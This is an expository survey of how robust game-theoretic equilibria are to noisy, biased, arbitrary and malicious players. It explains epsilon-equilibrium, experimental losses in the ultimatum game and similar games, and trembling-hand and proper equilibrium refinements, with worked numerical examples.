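# Robustness of Game Equilibria to Non-Rational Players, and How to Measure It

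## Equilibrium, welfare and the kinds of non-rational play

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others choose. Economists use it to analyse auctions, markets and voting, and computer scientists use it for networks whose machines have different owners. Its most common prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per participant, in which nobody could do better by switching alone. The usual justification is that every participant is rational and picks whatever is best given what the others do. But real participants misjudge things, follow habits, run faulty software and occasionally want to hurt each other. An equilibrium is robust to such players to the extent that the equilibrium or its payoffs persist when those players take part.

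Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) start *Large Games* from the common complaint that game theory's predictions do not withstand departures from rationality. The complaint matters to forecasters, who would mostly expect to observe equilibria that tolerate some irrational play. It matters at least as much to anyone who designs an auction or a network protocol, because the design has to work with whoever takes part. A Nash strategy is optimal if the other players play their own Nash strategies, but Gradwohl and Reingold (2014) note in *Fault tolerance in large games* that it has no general guarantee when some players are irrational.

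### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player a number, the payoff, for each combination of strategies. Higher payoffs are better. The listed strategies are called pure strategies. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as "left with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.3". The payoff from a mixed strategy is the expected payoff, the average of the payoffs from the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

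A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, write s\* for the whole set, s\*ᵢ for player i's part of it and s\*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Then s\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ),

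where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. It may have several, and they may differ in what they pay.

The stag hunt is a small game of that sort. It goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, though any of them might run off after a passing hare. In David Hume's version, two men in a boat get nowhere unless both row. The payoffs below come from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001). A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 if not, while a player who hunts hare always gets 3. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

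| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Neither hunter wants to switch in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria. The mismatched outcomes are not, since the lone stag hunter would do better by switching to hare. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Hunting stag then yields 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hare, so neither hunter can gain by changing that probability.

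The equilibrium condition limits what a player can gain by switching strategies, but not how much the switch can hurt everyone else. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Halpern (2008) describes a group of people at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no coalition can gain by leaving together. But if one person leaves for no good reason, everyone else's payoff drops from 2 to 0.

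### Welfare and the price of anarchy

Welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. In the stag hunt it is 8 when both hunt stag, 6 when both hunt hare and 3 when they mismatch. (The mixed equilibrium also has an expected welfare of 6.)

Whether a non-rational player does harm can depend on whose payoffs are counted. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, distinguish welfare, which counts everyone's payoff, from "residual welfare", which leaves out the misbehaving player's. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both are cooperating, and one then becomes unable to do anything else. The other ends up defecting. Welfare falls from 1 to 0.8, but residual welfare, which here is just the defector's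 payoff, rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Equilibria can be wasteful even when everyone is rational. Suppose 100 drivers can choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 100 minutes, and the narrow one takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it. If all 100 take the narrow road, each spends 100 minutes and nobody can save time by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a total of 10,000 minutes. Sending half of them each way would reduce the total to 50 × 50 + 50 × 100 = 7,500. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest achievable total cost, here 10,000 / 7,500 = 4/3. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) proposed the measure in *Worst-case equilibria*, first presented in 1999. For games with payoffs instead of costs, the ratio can be inverted, so that the highest achievable total payoff is divided by the worst equilibrium's total payoff.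 For the stag hunt this gives 8/6, also 4/3.

The price of anarchy measures how much selfish play reduces the welfare of the group as a whole. It does not measure robustness to error or malice. Roughgarden (2015) cautions in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that a bound on it is meaningful only if the players actually reach an equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) criticizes the measure for not addressing the more basic question of whether each player does at least as well as they could guarantee on their own against hostile opponents.

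### Four kinds of non-rational player

Here, a non-rational player is one who does not best-respond under the model's payoffs. The shortfall can be small, and in an ε-equilibrium no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. People fail to best-respond in different ways, and there are examples of each in traffic.

A noisy player usually chooses well but makes random mistakes, like a driver who knows the quickest way home but sometimes misses a turn. A biased player makes mistakes that lean in a predictable direction, like a driver who always underestimates the jam on the motorway and so always takes it. The two kinds of mistake may waste the same amount of time for one driver, but they affect traffic differently when a thousand drivers make them, because missed turns scatter cars over many streets while a shared bias sends all the extra traffic down one. Shah and Marden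 study an extreme case of each: a "confused" player, who picks every action with equal probability, and a "stubborn" player, who always repeats one action.

An arbitrary player is one whose behaviour we assume nothing about, not even how likely each action is. Computer scientists call such players "Byzantine", after a puzzle about soldiers who must agree on whether to attack when some of them may be traitors. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, use the word for machines in a shared backup network that are misconfigured, malfunctioning or compromised, and also for machines that pursue a goal the designer does not know about. A guarantee against arbitrary behaviour covers all of these, so the network's owners do not need to find out which is happening, but they must plan for the worst case, however unlikely.

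A malicious player acts to lower the payoffs of the others, for example by parking across a junction to hold people up. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) defines a malicious player's payoff as minus the sum of the non-malicious players' payoffs. Unlike an arbitrary player, a malicious player has a definite aim, so one can work out what they will do and how the others will respond. A malicious player can sometimes leave the others better off.

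Non-rational players can also be helpful. Aiyer and colleagues allow for "altruistic" machines, which follow the agreed program even when they would gain by departing from it. These machines are biased players by the definition above.

### Are they just rational players with odd tastes?

Game theorists usually reply that an "irrational" player is only a rational player with unusual preferences, and that the ordinary theory applies again once the analyst includes those preferences in the payoffs. One example gives this reply some support. Halpern cites studies of Gnutella, a file-sharing network of the early 2000s, in which almost 70 percent of users shared nothing and the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of the responses. Sharing used up bandwidth, risked a lawsuit and brought the sharer no files, so those hosts seem irrational if the payoffs include only these effects.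 But they may have enjoyed supplying music to others, in which case sharing could have been rational.

Babaioff and colleagues accept the reply for games in general but reject it for the games that people apply. Much of the field studies standard types of game, such as auctions and traffic networks, in which payoffs have a fixed meaning, like money gained or minutes of delay. An analyst who gave one driver a preference for traffic jams would no longer be studying the same traffic model. Because these payoffs cannot be arbitrarily strange, the original criticism still applies to these games. Also, a theorist who may rewrite payoffs freely can make any behaviour a best response, and then the equilibrium no longer predicts anything.

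Even where the rewriting is legitimate, it settles only what people will do. Tang and Xu (2025), in *AI Plays?*, argue that the payoffs which explain behaviour need not be the ones that measure how well off a person is. They write the payoff that drives a player's choices as δU + (1 − δ)D, where U is the player's true payoff, D is a distortion such as anger, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the player's degree of rationality. One of their examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other:

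| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Go straight | 2, −2 | −4, −4 |

Suppose the second driver is angry and gets a distortion value of 2 from going straight, with δ = 0.4. If the first driver also goes straight, the angry driver's behavioural payoff is 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 from crashing and 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8 from swerving, so the angry driver prefers the crash. The crash is still worse on the true payoffs, at −4 compared with −2 for swerving. An analyst who included the anger in the payoffs would predict the behaviour correctly but count the crash as the better outcome for that driver.

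"Non-rational" is a label relative to a model. A malicious player in the sense of Babaioff and colleagues is fully competent at maximising, but maximises something other than the payoff the model assigns to it. Calling such a player non-rational is a reminder that the model's payoffs still measure harm, whatever motivates the player.

### What may survive, and when to look

If one player in a game at equilibrium starts to behave non-rationally, three different things may happen. The equilibrium strategies may stop being best responses for the rational players, the rational players' payoffs may fall, and welfare may fall.

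For each of these, the answer can depend on whether the rational players have had a chance to adjust, that is, to change their own strategies because others are non-rational. Measuring before adjustment makes sense when the rational players have already committed to their strategies or do not know that anything is wrong. Measuring after adjustment makes sense when the game lasts long enough for them to notice and respond, as in Shah and Marden's models, where everyone but the deviant keeps learning. Before adjustment, the test of strategies is whether the old strategy is still a best response. After adjustment, the rational players are best-responding again by construction, so the test becomes how far they had to move and whether they settle down at all.

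Four small games show how loosely the three are connected. In the first, two people bid for an object in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The object is worth 10 to the first bidder and 6 to the second, and both start by bidding what it is worth to them, which is always a best response in this kind of auction. Then the second bidder gets carried away and bids 12. In the second game, from *Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2023), a producer makes one of two types of chip, and each user, here ten of them, gets 1 for matching the producer's type and −1 for failing to. The producer gets 1 for making the type it prefers and −1 for making the other, but for some unforeseen reason it now makes the other. The third is the game of chicken. It starts from the equilibrium in which the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and then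 the second goes straight too. The fourth is Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, which starts from mutual defection, and then one player switches to cooperating regardless of what the other does.

| Game | Old strategy still a best response? | Each rational player's payoff: at equilibrium → before adjustment → after | Welfare: at equilibrium → before adjustment → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction (welfare includes the seller) | Yes | 4 → 0 → 0 | 10 → 6 → 6 |
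| Chip producer and ten users | No | 1 → −1 → 1 | 11 → −11 → 9 |
| Chicken (true payoffs) | No | 2 → −4 → −2 | 0 → −8 → 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 0.2 → 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.8 → 0.8 |

In the auction, the honest bidder earns nothing but still cannot do better by changing strategy. The chip users' strategy fails completely, but they recover fully once they switch types. In chicken, welfare recovers fully after the rational driver adjusts, but the driver's own payoff does not, because adjusting means giving way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the non-rational player makes the rational one better off. Anyone who reports that an equilibrium "is robust" therefore has to specify which column they mean, and whether they mean before or after players adjust.

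How much one player can matter also varies from game to game. Gradwohl and Kalai measure this by the game's Lipschitz constant, the largest change that one player's action can make to another player's payoff. In their pandemic model, each of n people either stays at home for a fixed payoff or goes out for a payoff of 1 minus the share of the others who are out. One person's choice changes anyone else's payoff by at most 1/(n − 1), or 0.01 in a group of 101. The chip producer changes every user's payoff by 2, however many users there are.

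## Approximate equilibrium and what players lose by not best-responding

A strategy that falls one cent short of a best response breaks the equilibrium condition just as a ruinous one does. To tell the two apart, economists measure the shortfall. Let gᵢ(s) be the most that player i could gain by switching alone when the players use the strategies in s:

gᵢ(s) = max uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s),

where the maximum is over all of player i's strategies s′ᵢ. Then s is an ε-equilibrium if gᵢ(s) ≤ ε for every player i. With ε = 0, this is Nash equilibrium.

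Economists relied on approximate equilibrium before they had a name for it. Levine (2012), in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, gives the example of competitive markets, where the standard theory assumes that traders take the price as fixed. Even the smallest wheat trader could push the price up slightly by withholding grain, but nobody bothers for a few cents. Levine also treats ε as a margin for error in the model itself. If the model assigns an outcome a payoff of 10, the player's true payoff might be as high as 10 + ε. On that reading, a small ε covers unusual preferences as well as mistakes, and the analyst need not decide which of the two explains a player's behavior.

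### Well-supported equilibrium and exploitability

The definition above averages over a player's pure strategies, so a bad one counts for little if the player rarely uses it. A stricter version, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, requires every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability to have an expected payoff within ε of the best response's.

The two versions can give very different values of ε. In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter hunts stag 90 percent of the time and hare 10 percent. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and hunting hare has a payoff of 3. A hunter who mixes gets 0.9 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.54 on average, which is 0.06 less than the best response. These strategies form an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.06, but a well-supported one only for ε = 0.6, because hunting hare is 0.6 worse than hunting stag.

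Exploitability combines the players' gains from best-responding into one figure, usually the sum and sometimes the average. In this example the sum is 0.12. The name makes most sense in two-player games like poker, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, so whatever a player could gain by best-responding, the opponent would lose. Low exploitability does not imply high welfare, since exploitability is also zero when both hunters always hunt hare.

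### A bound on the cost of other players' errors

The same measure shows how well an equilibrium strategy performs when others err. Suppose player i keeps playing s\*ᵢ. Let p be the probability distribution over combinations of the opponents' actions under their equilibrium strategies, and let q be the distribution they actually play. Let δ be the total variation distance between p and q, which is the largest amount by which they differ in the probability of any event. Let R be the gap between player i's highest and lowest possible payoffs.

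Going from p to q means moving a total probability of δ from some combinations of actions to others. Each move changes player i's payoff by at most R, so the expected payoff from any fixed strategy changes by at most δR. For any alternative strategy a, it follows that:

- uᵢ(a, q) ≤ uᵢ(a, p) + δR, because the errors can raise the payoff from a by at most δR;
- uᵢ(a, p) ≤ uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, p), because s\*ᵢ is a best response to p;
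- uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, p) ≤ uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, q) + δR, because the errors can lower the payoff from s\*ᵢ by at most δR.

Combining these inequalities gives uᵢ(a, q) ≤ uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, q) + 2δR. A player who sticks to the equilibrium strategy therefore loses at most 2δR by not best-responding.

Suppose there are nine opponents, and each independently errs 1 percent of the time. The chance that none errs is 0.99⁹, or about 0.913. The opponents play their equilibrium strategies whenever none errs, so δ is at most about 0.087, and the equilibrium strategy is within about 0.17R of a best response. If the errors may be correlated, δ can be as high as 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which raises the bound only to 0.18R.

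The bound is loose because it assumes nothing about what opponents do when they err. In the stag hunt R is 4, so if the other hunter switches to hare 1 percent of the time, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.08. The true shortfall is zero, because stag is still the best response, with an expected payoff of 3.96 against 3 for hare. More generally, an equilibrium strategy that beats every alternative by at least m when opponents don't err remains an exact best response as long as 2δR is no more than m.

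The bound also gets worse as the number of players grows. With 69 opponents who each err 1 percent of the time, it reaches R, which is the most a player could lose anyway. But in many large games, players can lose much less than the bound allows. In Gradwohl and Kalai's pandemic model with 101 people, a 1 percent error rate changes the expected share of others who go out by at most 0.01. The payoff from going out therefore changes by at most 0.01 and the payoff from staying at home doesn't change, so a player who keeps to the equilibrium strategy loses at most 0.01 by not best-responding.

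Even if switching would not help, the player's payoff can fall by up to δR before anyone adjusts. With the nine opponents, this is about 0.087R.

### Collusion in long games

Even a small ε can allow behaviour very different from an exact equilibrium. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) shows this for an industry where a fixed number of firms sell in the same market for a fixed number of periods. In each period, every firm chooses how much to produce, and the total determines the price. The firms would earn more if they formed a cartel and all restricted output, but each could then earn still more by producing extra.

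If the firms optimise exactly and know when the last period is, the cartel collapses. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so every firm cheats then. Firms therefore have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and so on back to the start. Radner assumed instead that firms are satisfied with getting close to their best responses. The cartel can then survive for any given length of time in an approximate equilibrium, provided the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms.

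Two players play a prisoner's dilemma for T rounds. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for the rest of the game, so both cooperate throughout and earn 3T each. The best response to this strategy is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 3(T − 1) + 5 = 3T + 2. (Defecting earlier is worse, because each later round then earns at most 1 instead of 3.) So by not best-responding, each player loses 2 in total, or 2/T per round, which is 0.2 when T = 10 and 0.02 when T = 100.

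In every exact equilibrium of this game, the players defect in every round and get 1 each time. Letting them overlook a gain of 0.02 per round in a 100-round game triples what they can earn. The players could also plan to cooperate for only the first K rounds, for any K. The best deviation is then to defect in round K, which again gains 2 in total, so cooperation of any length is an approximate equilibrium with the same ε. This matches Radner's finding about cartels.

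The result depends on averaging the gain over the whole game. A player who reconsiders just before the last round can gain 2 in that round alone, which is hard to dismiss as too small to matter. So Radner's argument applies best to players who settle on a strategy at the start, or who follow a routine and seldom review it.

Radner also found that if there are many firms compared with the number of periods, every approximate equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome. For example, suppose production is free and the price is 1 minus total output. Two firms in a cartel each earn 0.125 per period, and a firm that cheats gains about 0.016, an eighth of one period's earnings. With 100 firms, each earns only 0.0025 per period, but a firm gains about 0.061 by cheating once, which is more than 24 periods' earnings. A firm that stays loyal to a large, short-lived cartel therefore gives up far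 more than an approximate equilibrium allows.

### How much people lose in experiments

The best-known experimental embarrassment for equilibrium theory is the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split $10, usually in steps of five cents, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer $0.05 and keep $9.95. In an experiment that Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir published in 1991, people played the game ten times with different partners. Levine gives these results for the tenth round:

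| Offer to the responder | Number of offers | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 or less | 3 | 66% |
| $4.00 to $4.75 | 11 | 27% |
| $5.00 | 13 | 0% |

The theory failed completely at predicting offers, since the most common offer was a hundred times the predicted one. Levine argues that the better test is how much money players lost by not best-responding, which he puts at an average of $0.99 per player per game. He compares this with the $10 at stake, but the two players share that $10, so the loss is also about a fifth of what each would get from an even split.

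Both proposers and responders lost money. A rejection costs the responder the amount on offer. The percentages in the table correspond to two rejections of $3.00 or less and three of $4.00 to $4.75. If those five offers averaged about $3.75, responders gave up roughly $19 over 27 games, which is about $0.70 per game, or $0.35 per player across both roles. Proposers lost money by misjudging what responders would accept. Those who offered $4.00 to $4.75 would keep $5.25 to $6.00 if the offer was accepted, but a 27 percent chance of rejection reduced their expected earnings to between $3.83 and $4.38, less than the certain $5.00 they would have earned by offering $5.00.

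Proposers had little chance to find this out, because they saw only the response to the offer they made. Someone who always offers $5.00 never learns whether $4.75 would have done just as well. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, review the theory behind this. Players who do not see what their opponents would have done in other circumstances can hold wrong beliefs about it indefinitely, and play can settle at something other than a Nash equilibrium. In a "self-confirming" equilibrium, players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about what they never observe.

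The best-shot game shows how much players can lose by not best-responding. Two players contribute money one after the other, and both receive a benefit that depends only on the larger contribution. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best by contributing $3.28, which gives each of them a benefit of $3.70. If the first player contributes $3.28, the second should contribute nothing. So the first player nets $3.70 by contributing nothing but only $0.42 by contributing $3.28. Prasnikar and Roth ran this experiment in 1992, and Levine reports that when players knew that their opponents had the same payoffs, no first mover contributed anything in the last eight rounds. When players knew only their own payoffs, most matches still ended with one player paying $3.28 and the other nothing, but the first mover paid in over half of those matches. These first movers earned $3.28 less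 than they would have by best-responding, but they could not have known this from what they had seen.

In the third game that Levine discusses, two players take turns either to grab a pot of money, which ends the game, or to pass, which doubles the pot. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 version there were four turns, the pot started at $0.50, and whoever grabbed it got 80 percent while the other got 20 percent. In every Nash equilibrium the first player grabs at once, but only 8 percent did so, and they were the ones making a mistake. Of the second players who reached the final turn, 18 percent gave up $1.60 so that the other would get $5.60 more. A first player on the third turn could therefore take $1.60 by grabbing or expect 0.18 × $6.40 + 0.82 × $0.80 ≈ $1.81 by passing. Passing was also better on the earlier turns. Players who grabbed early could not learn this from the game, because they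 never saw what second players did on the final turn.

Published figures for losses differ because only some allow for what players could have learned. Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, examined three experiments with stakes between $2 and $30 and found average losses of $0.03 to $0.64 per player. They allowed for actions that were best given what a player had had the chance to learn, even if they were not the best response to opponents' actual behavior. The $0.99 figure is instead measured against a player who knows exactly how opponents behave. Levine splits it into $0.34 of "knowing" losses, from responders who rejected money they could have had, and $0.63 of "unknowing" losses, from proposers who asked for too much or too little. (These add up to $0.97, slightly less than the total.) The knowing losses fall within the 1997 range.

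The ε in the definition of approximate equilibrium depends on what opponents actually do, so $0.99 is the right measure of how close play was to an equilibrium. Levine considers the $0.34 the fairer measure of how badly standard theory fails, which is reasonable if the question is whether people make sensible use of what they know. The losses players took knowingly are not necessarily mistakes, since a responder who turns down $3 may prefer that to letting a greedy proposer have $7.

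### Too many outcomes fit

If ε is $0.99, the observed pattern of offers in the ultimatum game is an approximate equilibrium, but so is one in which every proposer offers $0.05, as Levine acknowledges. Exact Nash equilibrium already allows much of this range. If responders plan to reject anything below $5.00, then offering $5.00 is a best response, and responders lose nothing by this plan because nobody offers less. If they plan to accept anything, offering $0.05 is a best response. Allowing an ε of $0.99 adds outcomes in which proposers make different offers and responders actually reject some of them.

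Small losses can also hide large differences in behaviour. Goeree and Holt published an experiment in 2001 on a lopsided version of matching pennies, which Levine also describes:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Top 50 percent of the time, and the column player chooses Left 12.5 percent of the time. In the experiment, row players chose Top 96 percent of the time, and column players chose Left 16 percent of the time. Against those column players, Top paid 84.8 on average and Bottom paid 73.6, so row players lost only about 0.4 on average compared with always choosing Top. They would have lost 5.6 if they had chosen Top 50 percent of the time, as in the equilibrium. The column players actually lost more than the row players did, about 5.9 on average.

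A small ε therefore narrows the range of possible outcomes more in some games than in others. Fudenberg and Levine found that the small losses implied a narrow range of outcomes in one of their three experiments, and Levine gives best-shot and competitive bidding as examples of games where this happens. When the range is wide, researchers also need an assumption about which errors people make. Quantal response equilibrium, for example, assumes that people make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff.

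### Small private losses with large effects on others

Like an exact equilibrium, an ε-equilibrium does not limit how much one player's errors can hurt the others. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made this point about whole economies in 1985. They called behaviour "near rational" if the loss from not optimising after a shock is "second order", meaning proportional to the square of the shock, which is much smaller than the shock itself when the shock is small. They showed that if some firms follow a near-rational rule of thumb, a change in the money supply can have a first-order effect on the economy, meaning one proportional to the shock.

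This is because payoffs are usually flat near their highest point. Suppose a factory that produces x units earns a profit of 20x − x². Profit reaches its maximum of 100 at x = 10. Each unit also causes 5 worth of pollution damage to the neighbours.

| Output | Factory's loss from not optimising | Extra damage to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 10.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10.01 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

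When the error shrinks by a factor of 10, the factory's loss shrinks by a factor of 100, but the damage to its neighbours shrinks only by a factor of 10. If the factory loses ε through its error, the neighbours can suffer up to 5√ε of damage, which is far more than ε when ε is small. An error can also help the neighbours, as when a factory that produces 9.9 units loses 0.01 and spares them 0.5 of damage.

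The direction of the errors matters when many players make them. If 100 such factories are as likely to produce 0.1 too much as 0.1 too little, the effects on the neighbours cancel on average. If all of them produce 0.1 too much, the neighbours lose 50. Each factory loses 0.01 in both cases, so ε is the same.

In Akerlof and Yellen's model, firms have some power over their prices and pay higher wages to get better work. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Jones and Stock, 1987) showed that neither feature is necessary. In its model, markets are competitive, and some firms hire more people when demand rises without working out whether this maximises profit. Their hiring pushes up wages, and optimising firms respond by cutting staff, but total employment and output still rise. A rule-of-thumb firm's loss is roughly proportional to the square of its hiring error, while the change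 in total employment is proportional to the shock.

A first-order change in employment does not always cause a first-order change in welfare, though. If the original equilibrium maximised welfare, then welfare would be flat there too, and small errors would do only second-order harm. The factory's errors matter so much to its neighbours because its most profitable output was already too high for the group as a whole. Jones and Stock cite a 1985 paper by Gregory Mankiw about another imperfect market, in which a monopolist leaves its price alone because changing it costs a little. Keeping the old price can cause a large loss to society even if it costs the monopolist little.

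### Everyone slightly wrong, or a few badly wrong

An ε-equilibrium requires that no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy, but experimenters usually report an average across players, as Fudenberg and Levine did. The same average can come from everyone losing a little or from a few people losing a lot. Levine notes that this matters most in large populations, where a small ε can mean that a small fraction of people are playing very badly.

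Whether many small errors or one large error does more harm depends on the game. If 100 factories each produce 0.1 too much, their average loss is 0.01 and the neighbours lose 50. If one factory produces 1 too much and the rest produce the right amount, the average loss is again 0.01, but the neighbours lose only 5. Suppose instead that 100 landowners each maintain a stretch of dike. A landowner who builds x metres too low loses x², and the sea floods everyone's land if any stretch is more than half a metre too low. The average loss from not optimising is 0.01 whether every stretch is 0.1 metres too low or a single stretch is 1 metre too low, but the land floods only in the second case.

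Auctions are also sensitive to the behavior of a few players. Levine describes asking about thirty friends to bid on a jar containing $3 in pennies, and reports that it typically sells for about $10 because the person who most overestimates the contents wins. The average loss is only about $0.23 per bidder, but the winner bears the entire $7. The responders' losses in the ultimatum game were similarly concentrated. In the tenth round, 22 of the 27 responders gave up nothing, and the other five gave up about $3.75 each.

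## Whether small mistakes have small effects

A mistake can be small because it reduces the player's payoff only slightly or because it happens rarely. The ε of an approximate equilibrium measures only the loss in payoff. A stag hunter who chases a hare one day in a hundred loses 1 unit of payoff that day and leaves his partner with nothing, but on the other 99 days both hunt as planned. Whether an equilibrium is robust to such mistakes depends on how often they happen and on what players do when they make them.

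### Trembling hands

Selten (1975) proposed the best-known test in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. As Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) explain in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Selten's idea was that people are never perfectly rational, so there is always some chance that a player's hand "trembles" and picks the wrong strategy. Suppose the players in an equilibrium s\* tremble slightly, so that every pure strategy has positive probability. The equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if there is a sequence of such trembles, shrinking to zero, along which each player's strategy in s\* remains a best response to the others' trembling strategies.

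For example, a committee of two adopts a proposal only if both members vote yes. Adoption is worth 1 to each of them.

| | Other votes yes | Other votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Vote no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both voting no is a Nash equilibrium, because a single yes vote changes nothing. But voting no is weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy is never worse and is sometimes better. If the other member votes yes by mistake with probability 0.001, voting yes has an expected payoff of 0.001, while voting no has a payoff of 0. Voting yes is better for any positive probability of a mistake, so the equilibrium where both vote no is not trembling-hand perfect. The equilibrium where both vote yes is trembling-hand perfect, since a member who switched to no would lose almost 1. Hillas and Kohlberg note that when two players choose simultaneously, an equilibrium is trembling-hand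 perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

Selten was mainly concerned with games with several moves, where an equilibrium can depend on a plan that nobody ever has to carry out. In the ultimatum game, for example, the responder may plan to reject anything below $5.00. If the proposer sometimes offers less by mistake, a responder who cares only about money does better to accept the lower offer. The only equilibria that pass Selten's test have the proposer offering $0.05 or nothing. Most real proposers offered far more, so passing the test does not mean that people will play an equilibrium.

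In games with several moves, players must also guard against their own future mistakes under this test. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Jean-François Mertens in which two people agree on the right decision but must vote on which of them will make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss determines who decides. If both expect to decide correctly, neither has a reason to avoid the job. But at least one of them must be at least as likely to make a mistake as the other, and that person does better by voting for the other. So in every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, at least one votes for the other. Eric van Damme proposed a version of the test in which players guard against other people's mistakes but not their own.

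### Which mistakes people make

Suppose the committee members can also walk out of the meeting. A member who walks out always gets −4. If only one walks out, the other gets −3 for voting yes and −1 for voting no.

| | Other votes yes | Other votes no | Other storms out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −3, −4 |
| Vote no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Storm out | −4, −3 | −4, −1 | −4, −4 |

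Storming out is worse than either vote whatever the other member does, so no rational member would choose it. Yet adding it as an option lets the equilibrium in which both vote no withstand some small mistakes. If the other member means to vote no but votes yes 1 percent of the time and storms out 1 percent of the time, the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = −0.02 from voting yes and −0.01 from voting no. Voting no remains better as the two mistakes become rarer together, so the equilibrium is now trembling-hand perfect.

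Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed a stricter test, proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones. Strategies are ε-proper if each player uses every pure strategy with positive probability and, whenever one pure strategy does worse than another against the other players' strategies, uses the worse one at most ε times as often. (This ε limits a ratio of probabilities and is unrelated to the ε in ε-equilibrium.) A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is also trembling-hand perfect.

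Because storming out is always worse than voting yes, it can be at most ε times as likely as voting yes. If ε is 0.01 and the other member votes yes by mistake 1 percent of the time, they storm out at most 0.01 percent of the time. Voting yes then has an expected payoff of at least 0.01 − 0.0003 = 0.0097, while voting no has an expected payoff of at most 0. So it is not a proper equilibrium for both members to vote no.

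Myerson's assumption suits people who take more care when more is at stake. It suits a faulty machine less well, because the machine may do something ruinous as often as something harmless. It also suits an angry committee member less well, because they may well storm out more often than they vote yes by accident.

An equilibrium needs to survive only one pattern of mistakes to be trembling-hand perfect, so passing the test is weak evidence of robustness. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs*, contrast trembling-hand perfection with Okada's 1981 strictly perfect equilibrium, which must have an equilibrium nearby under every pattern of small, independent mistakes. Both players voting yes meets this condition, but both voting no does not, because accidental yes votes may be more common than walkouts.

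Even strict perfection can fail to protect players if mistakes happen together. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, the payoffs match those of a firm deciding whether to stand by as a backup for two suppliers. Standing by pays 1 if exactly one supplier fails, −1 if both fail and 0 if neither does, while staying out always pays 0. If each supplier independently fails 1 percent of the time, standing by pays 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 − 0.01² = 0.0197 on average. But if the suppliers fail only when a storm stops both, which happens 1 percent of the time, standing by pays −0.01 on average, and the firm should stay out however rare the storms are.

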